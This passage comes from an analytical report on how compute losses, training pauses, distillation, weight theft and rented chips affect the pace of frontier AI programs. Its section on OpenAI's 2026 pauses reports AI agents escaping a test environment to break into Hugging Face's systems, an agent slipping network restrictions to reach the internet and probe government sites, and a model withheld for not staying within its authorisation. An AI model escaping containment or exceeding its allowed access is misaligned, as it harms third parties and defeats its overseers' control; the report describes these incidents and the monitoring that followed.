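If the model also includes researchers, who contribute two thirds of the input to research and grow in number 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Researchers matter somewhat more after physical damage than when compute growth slows, because a fire or a strike on an empty building destroys chips but leaves the researchers unharmed. With the same values, permanently losing half the compute eventually causes a delay of about 4.5 months, compared with 5.2 months when the model leaves researchers out.

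### What softens a loss

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an unfinished model. It protects the compute already used, as it did for Alder, and it can also shorten the delay when no site is free to finish the run. Suppose the damage comes when a run has used four fifths of its planned compute. The developer could stop there, use a smaller site for the short final training that turns the raw model into a usable product, and release it. By the logarithmic conversion, with *G* at 15, the result would be about one month behind the planned model, a much shorter delay than waiting six months for a replacement cluster. The estimate is rough, since a run that engineers planned to be longer may stop at an awkward point, but it explains why checkpoints are worth much more than they cost to store.

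A developer that loses a large share of its compute can keep its research at full strength, at least for a while, by shifting chips from customers to research. If it had divided its compute evenly between the two, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, it could make up for a 30% loss by cutting the compute that serves customers by 60%. A 50% loss would force it to turn away every customer, and any larger loss would cut into research. OpenAI had a smaller share of its compute to shift in 2024, when inference took only about a quarter of its compute spending.

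This buffer is limited. Developers often spread the chips that serve customers over many sites, with too few at any one site for a large final training run, so the reassigned chips may be useful only for experiments. The developer also loses revenue when it turns away customers. Doing so for two months to finish a run might be worthwhile, but doing so for a year might leave the developer unable to buy next year's chips. A government that thought the program vital could cover the lost revenue or seize surviving compute from other companies.

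The program must also decide which research to protect, and the model gives a rough guide. Suppose final runs take 10 of every 100 units of research compute, close to the share that Denain and Wu report for OpenAI, and the program permanently loses half of the total. If it cuts everything in half, its next model's time horizon is 27% shorter than planned, and the shortfall eventually grows to 46% because fewer experiments mean slower progress on methods. If it protects the final run, experiments fall from 90 units to 40, only 5 fewer than under the even cut. The next model is then as good as planned, and the eventual shortfall is 30%.

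But the same numbers imply that an undamaged developer should put about half of its research compute into final runs, whereas the three developers that Denain and Wu studied used between 10% and 23%. It seems more likely that the model undervalues experiments than that all three developers are making the same large mistake, so 30% is probably optimistic. Protecting the final run still looks right when it is close to completion, because the program gets a finished model for little additional compute.

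### Experiments that never happen

Cutting experiments harms later models but not the next one, so an outside observer who looked only at the next release would conclude that the damage had no effect.

In the model, this hidden delay depends on the total experiment compute the program has ever used. Suppose experiment compute grows fivefold a year, *λ* is 1, and the program stops all experiments for three months while final runs continue as planned. At the end of the stop, it has done a third fewer total experiments than planned and is about five weeks behind. A year later, it has done so much more research that the missing experiments make up under 7% of the planned total, and it is about one week behind.

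That result assumes that researchers can make up for lost experiments by running more of them at once, which is what setting *λ* to 1 means. Much research does not work that way, because a team that needs the result of one test before it can design the next cannot recover three months by running twice as many tests in the fourth. If every experiment depended on the one before it, a three-month stop would put methods three months behind for good. The delay for real programs lies somewhere between one week and three months, a wide range to result from a single assumption. It is probably nearer three months for tests of whether a method works at large scale, since each takes weeks and uses many chips.

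### The OpenAI pauses of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in 2026 while all of its hardware was working. The first pause followed a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

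The interruption lasted longer than two weeks for some of the work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Engineers reviewed the stopped work item by item to decide what could safely restart, and moved safety research to the new, more secure environments first. A program recovering from damage would also restart in stages, with some work resuming within days and some waiting for weeks after the official restart.

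The second pause began after 20 September, when an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet. The company stopped that run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI would restart only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

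This second pause ended on 1 October, although OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but that count starts on the day of the incident. Condon's report dates the announcement of the general halt to 25 September, so most of OpenAI's frontier training may have stopped for as little as six days.

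OpenAI kept releasing new models. GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, came out in early September, a few days after the large run restarted. GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, during the second pause, and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. A company can release a model during a training pause if it finished training that model beforehand. The first releases after a pause are therefore weak evidence of how much delay it caused, because any delay would affect models still in training.

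OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in late September and never released it. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Those two months are not a sound measure of the delay caused by the pause in training. OpenAI said it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its instructions and authorisation, which might have stopped the release even without the pause. GPT-6.2 Astra is also a different model and may be better than the one it replaced.

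OpenAI says that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not said how many months the delays lasted. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the timing of Astra's release was unclear even before the company slowed its development, so outsiders have no planned date to compare with the actual one. They also do not know how OpenAI used its chips during the slowdown. If researchers ran smaller experiments on the free capacity, part of the lost time was productive, whereas chips in a destroyed building could not have been reassigned.

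The safeguards may cause a longer delay than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If that overhead applied to all of the company's compute, *k* would be 1.2, and the logarithmic conversion would give a delay of about three and a half weeks for as long as the monitoring continues. The true delay is smaller because OpenAI does not monitor everything, but it could be comparable to a two-week stop, and a count of days without training would not include it.

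Benchmark scores would not reveal the two-week delay either. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about half a point every two weeks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra the top score, 166, and nobody can tell whether it would have been 166.5 without the pause.

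## How far does research go on with fewer machines?

A damaged program that gets no replacement chips can regain its old level of effective compute only through better methods. Estimates of how fast methods improve range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. They differ partly because researchers measure different things, and they all come from years when research compute was growing.

### Where better methods come from

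Researchers measure an improvement in methods by the training compute it saves. Some improvements change the architecture, the design of the neural network. The largest such change replaced the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. Other improvements change the training recipe, such as how a developer divides compute between a larger model and more training text.

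Better data save compute too. Developers once trained on raw web pages, but they now filter the text, generate some of it with other models, and buy tasks for models to practise on. Post-training, the last stage, turns a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions or reasons through a problem before answering. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some science and mathematics benchmarks. It also suggests that most of the overall gain probably comes from data, because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are not very different. The two models came out almost six years apart, and tenfold progress a year would make the later one a million times more efficient.

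A damaged program keeps its methods as long as its staff and copies of its code and data survive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Those gains are still available for the next run on the surviving machines, though the program may lose gains from methods that work best in very large runs. It also loses the experiments that were under way.

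### How fast methods improve

The usual figure of about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which starts from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of text it trained on. The paper assumes that better methods have the same effect as scaling up the model and its training text by a factor that grows exponentially over time, and it estimates that growth from published models. The estimated gain is about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. This covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One weakness is the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

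In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate that the progress not explained by larger training runs was equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute each year. They first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. To separate out the effect of larger training runs, they took three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained by the same recipe, and measured how much capability rose with compute within each generation. On average, multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 units. Capability at the frontier rose by a further 0.297 units a year that compute could not explain. Achieving that yearly rise through compute alone would have taken exp(0.297/0.168), or about six times, as much compute.

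The estimate depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to measure how much capability rises with compute. It is fourfold a year with Llama 2, fivefold with the first Llama and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and the full range is from 1 to 50. The less capability a generation gained from extra compute, the more of the overall progress the calculation attributes to methods. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

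They also calculate that with training compute held fixed, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the recent trend of 0.55. This figure is relevant to a damaged program, but it holds constant only the size of the final run. The experiments and staff behind the improvements kept growing throughout the period.

In a simpler analysis, MIRI took 13 scores on a benchmark index, found the models that had reached each score with the least training compute so far, and drew a line through them over time. The compute needed to reach a score fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average, and MIRI used these figures as its range. Some lines are plainly unreliable. One falls 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI trained Grok 3 with a great deal of compute and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a similar score a week later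 with far less. Methods did not improve that much in a week, and even without Grok 3 the line falls about 3,000-fold a year. Removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowers the weighted average to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold. After considering other work, MIRI's best guess is 20-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
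| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | The models with the most efficient methods | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Best guess for reaching a level that others have reached | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

The first range is wider than in the original paper because Epoch AI reports an interval based on updated data. The other estimates go beyond pretraining and are largely guesswork, because developers publish little about the compute they use for post-training.

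### Leading and catching up

MIRI's figure is higher mainly because it measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Anyone with release dates, test scores and compute estimates can measure this. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability that a given amount of compute can achieve. Measuring it requires estimating how well an old method would have done in a much larger run that nobody carried out.

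Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because a follower knows that the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's work. Alibaba, for example, released a Qwen3 model that beat a Qwen2.5 model it had released seven and a half months earlier, using about a tenth of the training compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that methods shared across the industry made compute 7.5 times more efficient over the period it studied, while the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. The compute used at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold over the same period.

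A damaged program still has its best model and knows how it made it, so training an equally good model on fewer chips is a catch-up problem, for which the faster rates are plausible. Surpassing that model is harder. If the program was in the lead and its rivals stop too, the frontier rates of three to ten apply. If its rivals keep going, the program becomes a follower, and its methods may improve faster than they did before the damage.

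The distinction also matters to a government that wants to keep a rival below some dangerous level of capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that falling compute requirements will eventually let developers train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, it would need only 1,000 after about four years of threefold annual progress, or after less than 14 months of sixtyfold progress. If a cluster of 1,000 chips survived, destroying large data centers would prevent such a model for no longer than those periods.

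### A 90% loss with no replacement

If a program loses nine tenths of its chips and never gets more, its methods must become ten times more efficient to restore its old effective compute. If they improve by a factor of *a* each year, this takes 12 × ln 10 / ln *a* months.

| Gain from methods per year | Full pace | Half the pace | 32% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months | 80 months |
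| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months | 49 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months | 32 months |

The second column assumes the loss does not slow research. The third halves the logarithmic rate of progress, so each gain takes twice as long. The last uses an assumption from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of the race between developers, that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute. Quadrupling the compute doubles the pace, and cutting it to a tenth reduces the pace to 32% of what it was. The modellers chose the square root and did not measure it.

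A program that gets back to its old level after 25 months is 25 months behind, because it has only returned to where it stood on the day of the damage. If it had planned to expand its chips 2.5-fold a year while its methods improved threefold, its effective compute by then would have been about 68 times the old level. The gap keeps widening because the undamaged program would have gained from both chips and methods, while the damaged one gains only from methods. The damaged program reaches the level planned for one year after the damage 35 months late if methods improve threefold a year, and 22 months late if they improve sixfold. At half the pace, those delays become 82 and 55 months.

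Even the full-pace column understates the effort needed to keep up the pace. In most fields of research, improvements become harder to find, so steady progress needs growing effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grow about threefold a year. If two research teams working side by side achieve twice as much as one, these equal growth rates imply that efficiency is proportional to all the research a program has ever done. To become ten times more efficient, the program must do nine times as much research as it has done in its whole history. That takes 25 months if its effort keeps tripling each year, and about eight years if effort stays at its level before the damage. A program with a tenth of its chips and no deliveries can keep hiring, but it cannot triple its experiments every year.

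### Whether progress needs large experiments

How much the pace falls depends on whether skilled people can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the firms responded by buying far more compute per researcher, compute and labour can replace each other to some degree. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly the mix of inputs responds to their relative price. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and at 0 an extra unit of either is useless without more of the other.

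The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, which suggests that careful researchers can do without many experiments. The second model assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current AI models. Those AI models had grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as compute became cheaper. Firms kept buying experiments anyway, and the estimate fell to about zero.

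The data are not enough to determine which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second could be badly wrong.

If the second model is nevertheless right, a damaged program that kept training models of the old size could run only a tenth as many near-frontier experiments, and its methods might improve at as little as a tenth of the old pace. The program could instead train models a tenth of the size. The second model counts experiments relative to the size of the program's own training runs, so the number of experiments would stay the same and research on these smaller models would continue as before. However, lessons from small models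 may not hold for large ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence of that problem. They removed improvements from the past decade from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Including other studies' estimates for the improvements they did not test brought the total to under 100, far short of 22,000.

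They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a high error and 29-fold at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. If that trend continues up to the size of 2023 training runs, it accounts for much of the missing gain. Together with a change in the training recipe that also helps more in larger runs, it explains 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions may therefore have come from putting more compute into a few good designs.

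If so, a program whose compute stops growing would also improve its methods more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. Better methods would make up for a 90% loss of chips in 68 months at the slower rate and 30 months at the faster one. The faster rate is the better guide, because a frontier program remains very large after that loss. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold cut would only return the program's largest possible run to its size about 17 months earlier.

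The result also relies on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and that Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 10²³. The experiments left out data and post-training, which Epoch AI thinks produced much of the recent gain. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger runs. If data matter that much, people can do part of the work without many chips, by writing and checking tasks.

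Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, supports the view that research can continue on little compute. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Half of them could have been developed with at most eight H100 chips. A program that had a million chips and kept a tenth of them would still have 12,500 times as many. But the count treats a minor adjustment the same as a new architecture, and Gundlach and colleagues found that a few changes produced most of the gain. Barnett also found that the compute used to develop the more demanding innovations doubles every year, so a tenfold loss would leave a program with the compute that such work needed a little over three years earlier.

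Damage to a program's machines would probably hurt its ability to test ideas at full size more than its ability to find them. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A program with few chips could go on producing ideas, but it would have to choose among them with less evidence, and it would discover some failures only in its next final training run.

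How much research slows when chips are lost is disputed, but a firm's budget gives a rough estimate. If the firm divides its budget sensibly, losing 1% of an input cuts research effort by roughly 1% times that input's share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which leaves about two thirds for compute and other costs. If all of that is compute, losing a third of the chips leaves about 76% of research effort, and losing 90% leaves about 22%. The rule is reliable only for small changes, so the 22% figure is much less certain than the 76% figure. Still, the estimates suggest that assuming research continues at half its old pace is probably too high after a 90% loss and too low after a loss of a third.

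### Researchers that run on chips

Human researchers survive the loss of chips, which softens its effect on research. But AI systems now do some of their work, and those systems need inference compute. Whitfill and Wu define the number of AI researchers as effective inference compute divided by the compute each one needs. If a program loses 90% of its chips and cuts every use equally, it immediately loses 90% of both its AI researchers and its experiments.

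Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute this work takes. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures, although they report OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share may have started near zero. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and people surveyed for the company's document on its Claude Mythos Preview model estimated that their productivity had risen roughly fourfold. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that theirs had risen by a factor of 1.4 to 2. More lines of code do not necessarily mean more progress, and people's estimates of their own productivity are hard to interpret, so the effect on research is probably smaller than Anthropic's figures imply.

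A damaged program can protect its AI researchers while they use only a small share of its compute. Suppose they use 5 units of every 100, experiments use the other 95, and the program loses 90 units. An even cut leaves half a unit for AI researchers and 9.5 for experiments. If managers keep all the AI researchers, experiments get 5 units. Once AI researchers use more than a tenth of the original compute, the chips that survive a 90% loss can't run them all. Under the spending rule, greater reliance on AI also makes the loss more damaging. If AI took over half of the work that people now do for a third of the budget, chips would account for five sixths of spending, and a 90% loss would leave about 15% of research effort instead of 22%.

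Chips that served customers are well suited to running AI researchers, which do not need a large connected cluster. A model with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, fits in the memory of about 35 H100 chips, so even a small surviving site could run one. A program that moved these chips from customers to research could restore much of its AI workforce within days, but it would still lack the large clusters needed to test its ideas.

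Models of AI-run research differ on how much a shortage of compute for experiments matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) deliberately leaves out limits on experiment compute and covers only when AI can replace human thinking, so its results do not apply to a program short of chips. Cunningham and colleagues count experiments as an input to research and also consider feedback, in which better AI models help find better methods, which produce better models.

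They measure capability on Epoch AI's index and estimate that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. Under their assumed returns to research, the feedback can sustain an acceleration by itself if each extra point raises research productivity by more than about 15% (1/6.5). Their rough estimate from engineers' reported gains is 9%, so they think the feedback is still below the threshold, but they say it appears to be getting stronger.

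Feedback below the threshold still makes damage worse. Suppose a loss would by itself leave methods 1% less efficient than planned. The program's models are then weaker and contribute less to research, which lowers efficiency by about another 0.6%, and that shortfall leads to further losses. With the estimate of 9%, the total eventually reaches about 2.4%. If the true figure were 12%, it would reach about 4.5%. A small error in measuring how much AI helps research therefore causes a large error in the estimated delay, and the error grows as the feedback approaches the threshold.

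## What can a damaged program copy, steal or rent?

The delays calculated so far assume that a damaged program recovers through its own research and purchases. It can also copy from a stronger model by training on its answers, download a model with published weights, steal an unpublished one, or rent chips in a country that the damage did not reach. The first three bring in capability directly, while renting brings in compute.

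Most of the evidence comes from China, where developers are short of advanced chips because of American export controls, not an attack. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the logarithmic conversion gives a lag of just over 12 months, or longer if running fewer experiments also slows the improvement of methods. Yet 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Either Chinese developers get part of their capability from outside, or a ratio of 16 exaggerates their shortage.

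### Distillation

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) answers questions or works through tasks, and a developer trains a weaker model (the student) on the results. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The student learns from solutions that already work, so its developer can skip many of the experiments needed to build the teacher.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Training on so few examples takes very little compute,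 but Alibaba had already spent a great deal on pretraining Qwen, and the examples would have been useless without a capable model to train.

Distillation therefore saves experiments and data, but the developer still has to pay for pretraining. It transfers narrow skills best, such as solving a type of mathematics problem or using a software tool, because a few thousand examples can cover them. It transfers broad knowledge poorly, because no practical number of answers covers everything the teacher model learned from its training text. Reuters notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

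American companies and officials made several allegations about distillation in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three had used resellers to get around this. In the same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

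The accusations then spread to more companies, and in September Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports figures for five of them, which the table shows beside the February figures.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February disclosure | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
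| Alibaba | | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, 12 times the February total. But the two totals cover different periods, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting such traffic, so distillation may have grown less than 12-fold.

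The US government made similar charges. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote in an April memo that distillation let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of obtaining billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

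On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign that had been running since July to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. It identified related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026).

The Chinese embassy called the April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and China's Ministry of Commerce called the September ones "groundless and legally unsound". Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. In talks with American officials in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

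No independent party has published the account records or training data that would settle whether the accusations are true, and the accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, which it has long supported. Even if every figure is right, the number of exchanges would not be enough to tell how much the student models improved.

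### How much distillation has mattered

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a roughly sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would give a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half, to six and a half months (summarised in Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). The 13-month estimate looks reasonable because it is close to the 12 months that the logarithmic conversion gives.

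The share credited to distillation is much less certain because it depends on the size of the compute gap. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, a ratio of just under five. The conversion gives a lag of about seven months for that ratio, which is nearly the whole observed gap, so distillation would explain almost none of it. The paper also cites a RAND estimate that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold, which would give a lag of ten months.

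The larger ratios are probably better for this purpose, because they compare only compute that can train frontier models, which excludes much of China's total. But published research, open models and experienced staff also help developers catch up, and a comparison of lags cannot separate their effects from those of distillation. Half a year is therefore better treated as the most time distillation has saved Chinese developers than as a central estimate.

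Tighter security may soon test how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. If distillation were worth half a year, Chinese models trained after the change should begin to fall further behind. The test works only if developers cannot distill another model instead, and anonymous sources told the news site The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK stresses that nobody has verified this.

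An earlier case suggests that such a switch can be quick. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign and saw nearly half of the campaign's traffic move to it within 24 hours.

Distillation would appeal to a damaged program because it can buy a model's answers once and reuse them in many training runs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that developers short of compute use the method for this reason. But Anthropic argues that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, since the student model still has to train on the teacher's output. A program that has lost most of its machines could distil a few skills into a model it already has, but it could not copy all of a frontier model's abilities.

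### Published weights

Anyone can download, run and further train a model whose weights are published. Most of China's leading developers publish their best models, according to 80,000 Hours, so the lag of Chinese models also roughly measures how far published models trail the frontier. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier in July, by the estimate given earlier. The 80,000 Hours figure of six and a half months is more recent and covers the best Chinese models across dozens of tests.

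Some abilities lag further than these averages. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest American models in cyber operations. A program that wanted a published model for cyber operations would face a longer delay.

Published model weights limit many of the long delays calculated for a program working alone. A program that loses 90% of its chips, gets no replacements and improves its methods threefold a year would be 35 months late in reaching the level it had planned for one year after the damage. If that plan matched the general frontier, and published models trail the frontier by six months, the program could download a model of that level six months late and run it even on a small surviving site. Delays of two or three years in the program's best available model are therefore plausible only if the other developers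 also stop work or stop publishing their models.

The download gives the program a finished model but not the training data, code or record of failed experiments behind it, so the program is not much better placed to build the next one. With a tenth of its chips, it can also run only a tenth as many copies as it had planned. It can still train the model further, as the Shanghai researchers did with Qwen, which requires a much smaller cluster than pretraining from scratch.

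An American laboratory with military customers might also refuse to build on a Chinese company's model, even if it scored well, because nobody can fully check how it will behave. Chinese developers might also stop giving their models away. According to 80,000 Hours, doing so makes it hard to earn money, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

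### Stolen weights

Weights are files, so a thief who copies them gets the finished model, even if its developer has not yet released it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a 2025 response to the MAIM proposal, Wildeford and Delaney judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep China competitive even if its own industry could not keep up. They pointed to RAND's 2024 work on securing model weights, which graded security on a five-level scale. The top level means protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might prefer laboratories to stay below level five, so that rivals could watch one another's projects and would have less reason for physical attacks.

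Jacob Coxon, who researched pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said in an October interview that he was 90% confident China already had spies in both companies. He argued that a longer American lead was worth little because China could take the companies' advances at any time. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reports the interview and a reply from Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, who called the remarks irresponsible. Coxon was describing what China could do, not a theft that had taken place, and his confidence that spies are present does not show how easily they could copy a frontier model.

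The value of a theft in months depends on the thief's own rate of progress. Suppose Birch is seven months behind Alder and steals Alder's best model, so that the two have equally good models that day. If Birch learns nothing else from the theft, its own research continues as before and produces a model as good as the stolen one seven months later. The benefit of the theft shrinks steadily to zero over those months, leaving Birch seven months behind again.

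A damaged program gains more from theft than an undamaged one. If damage had left Birch 17 months behind, the stolen model would be better than anything Birch could build for the next 17 months. A program that stole the leader's newest model every six months would never be more than about six months behind, even if it did no research and its own training clusters were destroyed. The possibility of repeated theft is the best argument that sabotage cannot hold back a rival with good spies.

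Besides using the model as it is, the thief could train it further or use its outputs to train other models. The owner would have no account to ban and no way to limit queries, and the thief could see the reasoning that OpenAI and Anthropic try to hide from distillers.

Stealing a model does not supply the chips needed to run it. Delaney raises the objection that a shortage of compute might leave China uncompetitive even if it had the same models as the United States. If one country has a sixteenth of the other's compute, it can run a sixteenth as many copies of the stolen model, whether as workers, soldiers' assistants or AI researchers. If the model matters mainly for a few uses, such as finding flaws in software, a handful of copies may be enough. If a country needs millions of copies, losing chips hurts it as much whether it stole the model or developed it.

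Theft also affects the argument for deterrence. A supporter of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney's post, suggested that stealing weights is arguably a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap that makes states feel threatened. A state with access to its rival's weights would have less reason to attack its rival's buildings, at least until the rival's advantage in chips worried it more.

The US has loosened its rules on legal transfers of model weights, though this makes little difference to spies. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of certain advanced models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

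### Rented chips abroad

A damaged program could rent chips in someone else's data center, sending its code and data there and receiving the results over a network. It could regain compute this way without importing or building anything.

Chinese developers already rely on rented chips. In October 2023 the United States barred sales of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not specify whether renting counted. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models in Singapore and Malaysia.

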